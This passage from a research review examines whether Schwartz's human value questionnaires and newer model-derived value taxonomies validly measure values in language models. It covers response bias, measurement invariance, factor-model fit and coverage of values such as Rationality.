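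Models then rated the same replies on the same six-point scale. A model's score for a value is its average rating of that value's items minus its average rating of all items, which corrects for a tendency to agree with everything.

This ties each item to evidence about people instead of an annotator's opinion, which is an improvement, but the evidence for any single item is weak. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values and found 549 such correlations among the 5,200 combinations. We would expect more than 200 even if none of the links were real. The scales are internally consistent, with alphas from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, but long scales easily reach high alphas. The method also still relies on self-report.

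The shared scale lets Han and colleagues check how accurately a model simulates different groups of people. They told GPT-4o to answer as a man or as a woman and compared the results with 37,498 respondents to the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored 0.58 higher on tradition as a man than as a woman, whereas real women scored 0.11 higher than real men. It also scored 0.74 higher on hedonism as a left-wing person than as a right-wing person, when the true difference was 0.03. These errors matter to anyone who uses GPT-4o to simulate survey respondents, and researchers could not detect them using a taxonomy without human data.

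### Four theories in one space

Some researchers think no single list is enough. Zhang and colleagues rely on Schwartz but suggest that scales designed for people may miss non-human features of a model's values, and they call for "LLM-native" methods. Two frameworks from 2026 show how several lists could work together.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, combine Schwartz's values with Moral Foundations Theory, a list of duties and a list of rights. They do so in three steps:

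1. Seven language models vote on where each text belongs within a theory, and people settle the cases that remain unresolved.
2. Texts from all the theories go into one pool, and a clustering method groups those with similar meanings. This produces 274 "anchors", general situations such as helping others or restricting individual freedom, which can belong to several theories at once.
3. An embedding model learns to place texts near others from the same branch of a theory, and then near the anchors they share with other theories.

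If Schwartz's scale is used beside lists of rights and duties, researchers can relate a reply that defends a user's privacy to a right, a duty and a Schwartz value at once. They can also see where two theories overlap without having to decide which is correct.

To measure how strongly a reply supports a value, a language model ranks it against texts whose scores Kim and colleagues have already estimated. The score θ of each text comes from how often it wins. For two texts A and B,

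probability that A ranks above B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB),

so a text that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time. Rankings were steadier than direct ratings. With ratings, different models disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes a value in 48 per cent of cases, and with rankings in 29 per cent, which is still a lot.

Kim and colleagues estimate the scores separately for each value and rescale them, so a score of 6 for security and a score of 6 for fairness do not mean equal support. The framework links the meanings of values from different theories but has no common unit of strength. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a model puts security before fairness.

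Schwartz's scale can show how values interact when a prompt asks for two at once. Similar values combined roughly as expected, while values that Schwartz treats as opposed forced a trade-off. When Kim and colleagues asked models to reject both conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other barely changed. This is some evidence that the conflicts Schwartz described also occur in models, at least when they follow instructions about values.

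### Twenty-eight lists side by side

Dong and colleagues test agents separately on each of 28 value systems from psychology, which have 332 dimensions in total, rather than merging the theories. In each of their 4,335 tasks, two values from the same system conflict, but the agent is not told this. Psychologists reviewed the tasks and two model solutions for each, one favouring each value. A language model scores what the agent does, and the results across many tasks are used to rank the values within each system.

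Using several lists covers more traits, since one list may include a trait that another omits. Keeping the lists apart also preserves each theory's own definitions. But security on Schwartz's list is never ranked against a value from a different list, so the 28 rankings do not form a single ranking.

Some of the rankings look contradictory. On the moral foundations list, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14 models, and on a list of everyday values, family loyalty was in the top two for ten. Yet benevolence, which covers much the same ground, was in the bottom three on Schwartz's list. This is probably because a value's rank depends on the tasks and on the other values listed. Care may easily outrank purity and authority, but benevolence has to outrank security and self-direction to place high.

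Both frameworks combine theories about people. Neither includes a taxonomy derived from models, although their methods would allow one. Kim and colleagues could add the ValueLex words as a fifth source of texts, and Dong and colleagues could write tasks that set Rationality against Social Responsibility.

### What a translation table would have to preserve

Using Schwartz's scale together with a model-derived one requires knowing how their scores relate. A translation table would first have to match the scales by meaning instead of name, or it would repeat the jingle and jangle fallacies. Embeddings can suggest matches. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, represents concepts from separate questionnaires as directions in one space and recovers the expected arrangement of 27 emotions. He adds that such placements are useful only if they are stable and interpretable.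 An earlier comparison of 459 psychological scales found plausible matches, but according to *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), the cut-off for calling two scales the same remained largely arbitrary.

Similar meanings are also not enough, because models that score high on one value may not score high on its apparent counterpart. The table would have to reproduce scores. In its simplest form, each Schwartz value would be a weighted sum of the model-derived dimensions, plus whatever they cannot explain:

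Schwartz score = a₁ × factor 1 + … + a₅ × factor 5 + remainder.

The remainder matters because scores on five factors cannot determine scores on Schwartz's ten values. Two models with identical scores on Ye and colleagues' five factors would receive identical translations, even if one valued hedonism far more than the other. A good table would also leave a value with no counterpart, such as "explainability", untranslated instead of forcing it into the nearest category.

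The translation table would also have to preserve the conflicts between values. Suppose openness to change is 0.8 times Risk-Taking and conservation is 0.7 times Rule-Following, each plus an unrelated remainder, and all the scores have the same spread. These weights are invented, but the correlation of −0.55 between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following comes from Ye and colleagues. The table then implies a correlation between openness and conservation of 0.8 × 0.7 × −0.55 = −0.31. If direct measurement of the same models gave −0.60, the translation would have lost about half of the opposition.

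Finally, the weights would have to hold for people as well as models. Otherwise, translated scores could not be used to compare the two, which was the reason for keeping Schwartz's scale. To estimate the weights, researchers would need to score the same people and the same models on both taxonomies. They could start with the study by Han and colleagues, whose human raters have already completed Schwartz's questionnaire and would only need to answer a second set of items about values such as accuracy and objectivity.

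## Do human value questionnaires measure the same thing in a model?

When Zhang and colleagues found that most models lie outside the range of human countries, they assumed that a given answer indicates the same amount of a value in a model as in a person. This is an assumption of measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations. If it fails, a gap between model and human scores may come from the questions rather than the values. Researchers could then no longer use Schwartz's scale to compare models with people, which is its main advantage.

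### Equal scores from different traits

Factor analysts describe the answer to one questionnaire item with an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The intercept is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait level is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait, and the error covers everything else. The table gives invented figures for an item about security and leaves out the error.

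| | Intercept | Loading | Answer at trait 2 | Answer at trait 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

At a trait level of 2, the human and the model both answer 4. Raising the trait level to 3 raises the human's answer by 1 but the model's by only 0.25, so a researcher who applied the human equation to the model's answer of 4.25 would estimate its trait level at 2.25 instead of 3. A model with a trait level of 0 for security would still answer 3.5, the same as a human with a trait level of 1.5.

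Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, distinguish three grades of invariance, from weakest to strictest:

- **Configural:** the same items go with the same values in both groups.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal too, so researchers can compare how values relate to one another and to attitudes.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are also equal, so researchers can compare average scores.

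The human and the model in the table fail the metric test and therefore the scalar one. Lin requires scalar invariance before comparing human and model scores directly. For answers on a short ordered scale, the usual equivalent is threshold invariance, which means that respondents in both groups move from one option to the next at the same level of the trait. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 92 per cent of the squared gap between models and people to a difference in averages, so their result needs the strictest grade of invariance.

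### The call for tests made for AI

In a position paper first released in July 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test:

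1. They choose the behaviour they want to explain and a population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
2. They propose traits that could explain it, such as the Big Five.
3. They write items whose answers should vary with each trait.
4. They give the items to a sample of the population, estimate the loadings, replace poor items and repeat.
5. They use the finished test to score individuals from that population and predict what they will do.

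Anyone who gives the finished test to a model starts at step 5. The loadings from step 4 may not hold for the model. The traits from step 2 may not apply to it either, since psychologists proposed them to explain the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives.

Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 answered a Big Five questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The squares of these loadings show that open-mindedness explains 36 per cent of the variation in the people's answers and about 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's. None of the item's five loadings for GPT-4 reached 0.3, the usual threshold for this test. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

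The example explains the idea well but is weak evidence. The human loading is based on differences between 470 people, and GPT-4's on differences between runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a stable level of open-mindedness, its answers would differ between runs only by chance, and the loading would be low even if the item was good. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but add that other ways of creating variation, such as having the model play different people, did not produce invariance either.

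Their warning about averages is more persuasive. Many personality tests include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. A model that picks the same option for every item will score near the middle, because its answers to the two kinds of item cancel out. Human averages on this test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, so such a model can look human without responding to the content of any item.

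### Fifty-six models and 29 instruments

Comparing many different models avoids the problem with repeated runs. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) counted each of 56 assistant models as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. The models completed five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk preference, which included both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. None of these 29 instruments was Schwartz's.

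The researchers wanted to separate a trait from a response bias, which is a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item is about. The best-known form is agreement bias, or acquiescence. For anxiety, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" a reverse-keyed one. If T is the trait, b the bias and m the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's average answers are

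forward items = T + b,
reverse items = 2m − T + b.

On a scale of 1 to 5, an anxious respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones. A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. The two averages will therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

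| | Correlation of forward and reverse averages | Share of variance due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% |
| 56 models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |

The ranges cover the five personality traits. The two columns show the same result, because Meyer and colleagues calculate the share from the correlation r as (1 + r)/2. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stay between +0.55 and +0.74 without them.

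Some models favoured the top of the scale and others the bottom, which counts against a tendency to agree as the explanation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for the effect of agreement bias in human surveys. It also describes an earlier study in which models' answers changed with the wording of a question, but in no consistent direction.

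Response bias can also make a poor scale look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated at all, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 for one task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. Meyer and colleagues tried ten ways of presenting the items, and the pattern held in all of them.

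### How much of an answer is bias

The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is the share of the differences between models that bias accounts for, not its share of each answer. If the trait has a variance of 1 among people and the bias a variance of 0.15, bias accounts for 0.15/1.15, or 13 per cent, of the differences between people. If models had the same bias variance but similar training had reduced their trait variance to 0.02, bias would account for 0.15/0.17, or 88 per cent. A high share can therefore mean that the bias is large or that the models barely differ in the trait.

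Meyer and colleagues also report that, across 14 instruments, the bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise from the human answers, but averaging also lets people's opposite biases cancel out. On the personality scales, the proprietary models had about the same bias as the median individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

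The study's headline figures apply best to small open-weight models, since the median model size was 7.5 billion parameters. Bias fell only slightly with size among the open-weight models, and the ten proprietary models tested are too few for firm conclusions. The method also counts a flattering self-description as part of the trait. A model that has learned to call itself kind will agree with "kind" items and disagree with "unkind" ones, so its bias score will be zero.

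### What follows for Schwartz's questionnaires

Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who holds the value being measured, so the scale for a single value has no reverse-keyed items. Response bias inflates Cronbach's alpha most in scales with this design. If a model favours high answers, its answers about security will be similar whether or not it has a consistent position on security.

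But Schwartz measures many values at once, and this allows a correction that a scale for one trait does not. Researchers subtract each respondent's average answer over the whole questionnaire. If a model adds the same bias b to every answer, then

(security + b) − (average of all values + b) = security − average of all values,

and the bias disappears. Since Schwartz's theory is about priorities, nothing he needs is lost. The large biases that Meyer and colleagues found would do little harm to a corrected Schwartz profile if they were the same for every item.

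Human value questionnaires probably don't measure the same thing in a model. When Ye and colleagues applied a correction to the questionnaire answers of 17 models in 2024, the pattern that Schwartz predicts still didn't appear. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from STONIC, a study that gave 35 open-weight model configurations both the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and situations to complete in free text. The median rank correlation between the two sets of values within the same model was 0.04, based on 14 cases. Both methods used Schwartz's values, so at least one of them must have measured those values badly, unless the models had no stable priorities to measure.

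### Schwartz's scale also fails between countries

Defenders of human scales can reply that the scales fail the strict test with people too. Davidov and colleagues analysed answers to the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire from 39,596 people in 20 countries. They had to merge three pairs of neighbouring values, which reduced the ten values to seven. The seven-value model fitted acceptably when they required the same structure in every country, and also when they required equal loadings (a CFI of 0.91 both times). When they added equal intercepts, the CFI fell to 0.82, and they advised against comparing averages across all 20 countries.

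They could still compare some countries. For Denmark and Spain, they let five items have different intercepts and kept the rest equal, a compromise known as partial scalar invariance. On this basis, security mattered 0.91 points more to people in Spain than to people in Denmark. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* also reports partial scalar invariance for all four of Schwartz's higher-order values except openness to change. It finds no adequate support for comparing averages on the main moral foundations questionnaire.

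This reply shows that a failed scalar test is no reason to discard a scale, but it doesn't show that models are in the same position as countries. The 20 countries passed the first two tests and failed the third, whereas models seem to fail earlier. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies in which factor models based on human data fitted AI models' personality answers poorly, and notes that value questionnaires also gave correlations that contradict the theory. Adjusting five intercepts can't fix these problems.

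Some researchers reject the strict requirement altogether. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the apparent failure is an arithmetic effect of group averages close to the end of the scale. If a group's average answer is 5.8 out of 6, nearly everyone has chosen 6, so the items have little room to vary together. They propose judging a scale by whether it relates to other variables as expected, and they find that a lack of invariance does not affect those relations.

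In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak, Davidov, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) reply that factor models for ordered answers can handle averages near the end of a scale. The proposed alternative is to compare how a scale relates to other variables in two groups, which they call circular because it already assumes that the scale's scores are comparable. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answer with a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on a closed scale produce the failures of measurement invariance.

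The point about arithmetic probably applies to assistants, which often give extreme or identical answers, as GPT-4 did on 18 of 60 items. But human questionnaires have also done badly with models on the looser standard. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The test scores related to one another roughly as they do in people, but not to behaviour as expected. Models with higher sexism or racism scores tended to show less of that bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods. None of the three is a Schwartz test, but the result makes it hard to excuse a lack of invariance in models by arguing that the scores still predict behaviour.

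### Whether other formats escape the problem

A model can't favour one end of a scale when it answers in free text. Lin points out that when Ye and colleagues scored free text, the models' values largely reproduced Schwartz's circle, and suggests that the earlier failures may reflect an unsuitable method rather than a trait the models lack. This is a good reason to doubt the questionnaires, but weaker evidence for the circle, because the scoring model may itself have supplied some of the expected relations between values.

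Free text doesn't guarantee invariance either. The item equation still applies if we treat the scorer's rating as the answer. A model made encouraging by its training will write favourably about almost any goal a user mentions, which amounts to a high intercept. That would explain why all 17 models scored at least 0.85 on spirituality. To compare models with people, researchers would need to have people answer the same prompts and check that the scorer's ratings relate to an independent measure of values in the same way for both.

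Asking models to choose between actions is no more reliable. In the tasks that Meyer and colleagues used, many models chose options by label or position rather than content. Such a preference could be mistaken for a value in GYROval, which measures where models stand on two broad cultural dimensions. Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of 20 models stayed much the same across roles and topics, even when scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. The ranking of the 11 models they also tested in Russian was similarly stable across the two languages. But they kept the two options in a fixed order, and in 129 of the 141 items they could classify, the answer that raised a model's score came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore have ranked high every time. A small pilot had found no substantial effect of order, but they acknowledge that they can't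 rule out a subtle one, and plan to repeat the test with the options swapped.

### A bad instrument or a bad taxonomy

A taxonomy is a list of values with claims about how they relate. An instrument is a set of items with a response format and a scoring rule, and one taxonomy can have many instruments. Meyer and colleagues show that certain instruments work badly in models. Whether security or benevolence is a useful concept for describing a model is a separate question.

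Schwartz's own questionnaires show why it matters whether the fault lies in the items or in the list of values. After the 21-item version failed invariance tests between countries, Cieciuch and Davidov tested the 40-item version on 1,204 people in Germany and Poland. It reached partial scalar invariance for nine of the ten values. *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (2014) reports full scalar invariance across nearly all of eight countries for 10 of the 19 narrower values. Better items fixed much of the problem, and the German and Polish study kept the same list of values.

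Han and colleagues made a similar attempt for models by using realistic replies. But they selected the replies using data from people, so the loadings could still differ in models.

New content does not fix a bad questionnaire either. Contreras's questionnaire was written for language models, but their self-descriptions on it were only weakly linked to their behaviour. Sühr and colleagues want new traits as well as new items, but they hold both to the same standards. They warn that a test may not even measure the same thing in two different models. The model-derived taxonomies have not met those standards. Ye and colleagues, for example, did not check whether the loadings in their five-factor system stayed the same when models were told to hold a particular value.

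The kind of failure can help to tell the two faults apart.

| Finding in models | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Answers change when the options are in a different order | Instrument |
| Forward and reverse items for one value disagree | Instrument, or no stable value |
| Two methods rank the same values differently | At least one instrument, or no stable value |
| Several sound instruments agree, but values that should conflict rise together | Taxonomy's claims about structure |
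| Models differ reliably in ways that no listed value captures | Taxonomy is incomplete |

Most of the evidence against human questionnaires belongs in the first three rows. It is good reason to distrust a model's score on Schwartz's scale, but it does little to support preferring Competence or Rationality to Benevolence. Evidence for the last two rows would require an instrument that works in models.

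Researchers could keep Schwartz's values and build a questionnaire that lets them correct for response bias. For each value, they could add portraits of people who do not care about it, such as someone to whom a secure country matters little, and give the full set to people and to several dozen models. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would take less work but has not yet been tested. With either design, researchers could estimate the bias, remove it, and run the three invariance tests on the corrected answers. If the items for a value still did not correlate with one another in models, that would be some evidence against the taxonomy.

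## Are the model-derived dimensions different from Schwartz's?

Even a questionnaire free of response bias needs a list of values to ask about, and Competence or Rationality belongs on it only if it captures something Schwartz's values miss. A new name doesn't show that it does, because researchers can divide his circle in many ways. A dimension is new if models' scores on it can't be worked out from their scores on his values, or if it has no place on his circle. Ye and colleagues scored their subjects on Schwartz's ten values as well as their own five factors, so their published figures help with both checks.

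### How much the five factors share with Schwartz's values

The table shows how each of Schwartz's values correlates with the five factors, listing the values in their order around the circle. The last column gives the share of each value's variance that the five factors together explain, which can be calculated from these correlations and those between the factors.

| | Social Responsibility | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality | All five |
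|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.049 | 0.595 | −0.356 | 0.164 | 0.083 | 40% |
| Stimulation | 0.040 | 0.584 | −0.196 | 0.310 | −0.096 | 38% |
| Hedonism | −0.295 | 0.491 | −0.319 | 0.049 | −0.272 | 32% |
| Achievement | 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.198 | 0.655 | 0.062 | 51% |
| Power | −0.351 | 0.159 | −0.197 | 0.101 | −0.098 | 16% |
| Security | 0.318 | −0.779 | 0.624 | −0.057 | 0.211 | 70% |
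| Conformity | −0.119 | −0.715 | 0.424 | −0.133 | 0.171 | 59% |
| Tradition | 0.188 | −0.570 | 0.360 | −0.063 | −0.113 | 42% |
| Benevolence | 0.645 | 0.087 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 46% |
| Universalism | 0.412 | 0.177 | −0.154 | 0.114 | 0.465 | 42% |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of variance they have in common. Risk-Taking shares 61 per cent of its variance with Schwartz's security value and 51 per cent with conformity, Self-Competence shares 43 per cent with achievement, and Social Responsibility shares 42 per cent with benevolence. Rationality's closest match is universalism, with which it shares 22 per cent.

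Some of this overlap is built in. Risk-Taking's 24 values include "conformity", "stimulation" and "tradition", and Self-Competence's six include "achievement". These are Schwartz's own values, so each factor partly correlates with itself. The overlap doesn't support the claim that the factors are new discoveries about models, because they were built partly from his framework.

A single correlation also understates the overlap, because several values together can explain more than the best one alone. For two predictors with correlations r₁ and r₂ to the outcome, and ρ to each other, the joint share is

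R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × ρ) / (1 − ρ²).

Rationality alone explains 22 per cent of the variance in universalism. Social Responsibility correlates at 0.412 with universalism and at 0.40 with Rationality, so the two factors together explain 28 per cent. All five factors explain 42 per cent.

To judge how new Rationality is, we would need the reverse calculation, with all ten of Schwartz's values predicting it. We can't do this exactly because Ye and colleagues don't report how the ten correlate with one another. If the ten were uncorrelated, we could add up their squared correlations with Rationality, and they would explain 42 per cent of its variance. But we know they overlap because the same sum for Risk-Taking is 250 per cent, and no share can exceed 100. The true figure for Rationality could be higher or lower than 42 per cent, but not lower than 22.

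Rationality's alpha of 0.722 implies that roughly 28 per cent of the variation in its scores is measurement error. Rationality shares another 22 per cent with universalism. The remaining half or so could be both real and new, though Schwartz's other nine values may explain some of it.

Ye and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that models and people diverge, and add that this fits with models often being more rational than people. The second point confuses how high scores are with how they vary together. A correlation measures only how they vary together, so it would be the same if every model scored twice as high on Rationality. Ye and colleagues also did not score any people on Rationality.

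The table also shows that the new system's five factors together explain only 16 per cent of the variation in power, although two of the prompts told models to desire power. Using only these five scores would therefore lose most of the information about whether a model favours control over others.

### Which factors have a place on the circle

If a factor belongs on Schwartz's circle, its correlations with his ten values should decline in order on either side of a single peak. Risk-Taking fits this pattern exactly. Its correlation is highest with self-direction, falls through stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power to its lowest point at security, then rises through conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism back to self-direction. Risk-Taking is therefore the same dimension as Schwartz's axis from conservation to openness.

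Self-Competence fits almost as well, with only hedonism out of order. Rule-Following has its highest correlation with security and its lowest with self-direction, as expected, but its correlation with achievement is too high. Social Responsibility has its highest correlation with benevolence and its lowest with power, but its correlation with security is too high.

Rationality fits Schwartz's circle worst. Its correlations peak at universalism and again at security, but the correlation with tradition, which lies between them, is negative. Correlations as small as 0.2 can vary by chance, particularly with only 33 models, so this doesn't prove that Rationality lies off the circle. Still, it is the only one of the five dimensions that fails both tests, and the rest of the case for novelty in this system depends on it.

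### Prompts taken from Schwartz's list

For all these figures, Ye and colleagues deliberately varied the subjects by giving each model 21 prompts, 19 of which described Schwartz's narrower values. If the prompts create the variation, the correlations may reflect the prompts rather than the models.

A small calculation shows how far this could go. Four prompts concern self-direction, stimulation or hedonism, and five concern security, conformity or tradition. Suppose each of the four raises a subject's Risk-Taking by one point and lowers its security by one, each of the five does the opposite, and the other 12 do nothing. Across the 21 prompts, both scores then have a variance of 0.43, and their covariance is −0.43. Suppose also that the models differ on each score for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 0.12. The correlation is

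−0.43 / (0.43 + 0.12) = −0.78.

The invented numbers give the same correlation as the real data, although in this example Risk-Taking and security are unconnected in every model's ordinary behaviour.

The match between Risk-Taking and Schwartz's circle is not good evidence that models organise their values as people do, since the prompts may have produced that match. The prompts also make a new dimension harder to find. None of them asked a model to be objective, accurate or logical, so those values were less likely to vary. Rationality emerged anyway, which counts in favour of treating it as a new dimension.

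Even Rationality's correlation of 0.465 with universalism could come from a prompt. The prompt for tolerance, which is part of universalism, describes an assistant that desires "being open-minded and accepting of people and ideas", even in disagreement. A model that follows this prompt will probably sound more neutral, and neutrality is one of Rationality's four values. If this explains the correlation, Rationality has less in common with universalism than the figure suggests.

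The study shows only that models' answers to requests for advice vary in how much they appeal to logic, evidence and neutrality, and that Schwartz's values account for some but not all of this variation. It is unknown how many other dimensions might exist, because the study's design gave them so little chance to appear.

Ye and colleagues could separate the effects of prompts from differences between models with their existing data. Subtracting each prompt's average over the 33 models from every score for that prompt would remove any effect the prompt has on all models alike. The remaining correlations would reflect differences between models, or between their reactions to the same prompt. The researchers could also add prompts for accuracy, logic and confidentiality to see whether these produce further factors.

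### Which system fits the data better

Ye and colleagues also used confirmatory factor analysis to compare three models, one with their own five factors, one with Schwartz's four higher-order values, and one with his ten basic values.

| System | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Schwartz, four values | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
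| Usual threshold | 0.90 or more | 0.08 or less |

They conclude that their system fits the data better. It does fit better by CFI, but it fits worst by RMSEA, and none of the three systems comes close to the threshold for either measure.

The two measures can disagree because only one of them depends on a baseline. Write χ² for a model's misfit and df for its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of correlations it has to predict without adjusting itself to them. For a sample of N,

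CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of the baseline),

RMSEA = √((χ² − df of the model) / (df of the model × (N − 1))).

Stronger correlations in the data make the no-correlation baseline fit worse, so a sensible model more easily looks good by comparison. Suppose the five-factor model has an excess misfit of 32 against a baseline of 100, and the four-value model has 22 against 50. Their CFIs are 0.68 and 0.56. But with equal sample sizes and degrees of freedom, the five-factor model's RMSEA is about 1.2 times as high, as in the table. Ye and colleagues had dropped values that didn't load clearly on their factors, which probably favoured their system on CFI.

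The comparison was also uneven because Ye and colleagues built their system from half of the data and tested it on the other half, while they tested Schwartz's on all of it. Holding data back is good practice, but it was less useful here if they split the subjects at random, because almost every model and prompt would then appear in both halves. Half of the 693 subjects was also fewer than the five per value they wanted, so they resampled the same subjects to reach that number, which added no information. AIC and BIC, two measures that penalise complexity, also favoured the new system, but they can only rank statistical models fitted to the same data.

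More importantly, the model that fit worse used Schwartz's categories but not his items. Ye and colleagues used an embedding model to assign each narrow value from their own system to the Schwartz value with the most similar meaning. Even words such as "punctuality" and "evidence-based" had to be assigned, though his list has no obvious place for them. The low CFI shows that his categories are a poor way to sort Ye and colleagues' vocabulary, not that his own items would fail to group together in models.

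The drop in fit from 0.56 to 0.23 suggests that something went wrong in the sorting. Dividing four groups into ten narrower ones should barely lower the fit, because a ten-value model can reproduce a four-value one if the values within each group correlate perfectly. Either the embedding model must have grouped the words differently the second time, or the analysis must have prevented the factors from correlating.

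Schwartz's theory fits human samples much better, with revised models of 19 and of seven values both reaching a CFI of about 0.91. The human studies had advantages, since psychologists had written every item to measure one value, and CFI tends to fall as the number of variables grows. The ten values don't always separate cleanly in people, either. Davidov and his colleagues merged six of them into pairs when analysing European survey data. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, question whether this merging is meaningful and propose an alternative. Still, the CFI of 0.23 for AI models is far below anything in the human studies above.

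### What falls outside Schwartz's list

A value system can fit the data poorly and still include the relevant values. When Ye and colleagues checked both systems against real conversations, Schwartz's ten values missed 7 per cent and their own 123 missed none. But they don't report a comparison between Schwartz's ten and the names of their own five factors, which would be the fair one.

Their figures contain a weak hint in their favour. The average conversation touched 47.6 of the 123 values, so the average value appeared in 39 per cent of conversations. If ten values that common occurred independently, fewer than 1 per cent of conversations would contain none of them, but 7 per cent contained none of Schwartz's ten. The hint is weak because values tend to occur together, which also raises the share of conversations with none of the ten.

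Coverage is also a low standard. In a conversation about a business plan, the assistant's main concern might be whether the sales figures are right. If the conversation also touches on achievement, the list would cover the conversation but miss the consideration that decided the answer.

Huang and colleagues compared Schwartz's list with 3,307 values from Claude's conversations and found a counterpart for everything on his list, which is unsurprising given the size of that set. The number of the 3,307 that have no equivalent on his list matters more, but they did not count it.

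One of their matches suggests that Schwartz's list covers part of the field of knowledge. They pair his stimulation with "intellectual curiosity and exploration", among others, and his self-direction already includes independent thought. The desire to find things out therefore has a place on his circle, but there is no obvious place for standards for judging claims, such as accuracy, rigour and neutrality. These standards are close to what Ye and colleagues call Rationality, so two quite different methods point to the same omission.

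The dimensions of ValueLex look less new. Biedma and colleagues themselves see achievement and power in Competence, benevolence and universalism in Character, and conformity, tradition and security in Integrity. These values belong to three of Schwartz's four groups, namely self-enhancement, self-transcendence and conservation. On this reading, ValueLex restates those three groups in more professional vocabulary and differs by having no counterpart to the fourth, openness to change. However, the mapping is only a judgement about meanings, and it is loose in places. Power, in Schwartz's sense of status and control, is hard to find in Competence words like "accuracy" or "helpful".

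### When people fit the list worse than models do

*Lessons Without Borders?* reports that Schwartz's values fit the morals that models drew from stories better than the morals that people drew. If his list suited people and not models, we would expect the reverse. The study used plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each into 14 languages. For every summary in every language, three people each wrote the moral of the story, which gave 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote one each, which gave another 392. The two models then judged which of Schwartz's ten values, if any, each moral expressed.

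| | Human morals with no Schwartz value | Model morals with no Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Judged by Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Both judges found that human morals fit none of the listed values far more often than the models' morals did, but they disagreed so much on how often this happened that the percentages themselves mean little. The examples suggest that the gap arose because people sometimes wrote general remarks about life where the models named values. For a Korean novel, one person wrote "Fate takes strange paths", while GPT-4o wrote that selfless love and the willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival. The models also concentrated on values that were already common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and used power and hedonism less.

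Some of the gap may come from how the researchers cleaned their data. To exclude people who had used a chatbot, they replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because these closely resembled model output. This could have removed some conventional morals that people wrote themselves. It could not explain most of a gap as wide as GPT-4o's, though it might explain a larger share of Gemini's.

The researchers told the models to answer as a native speaker from the country in question. In that role, and on a task about human life, the models expressed Schwartz's values more plainly than people did. This shows that text doesn't fall outside his categories just because a language model wrote it, but the study doesn't measure what assistants value when they give advice.

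### Schwartz's circle inside a model

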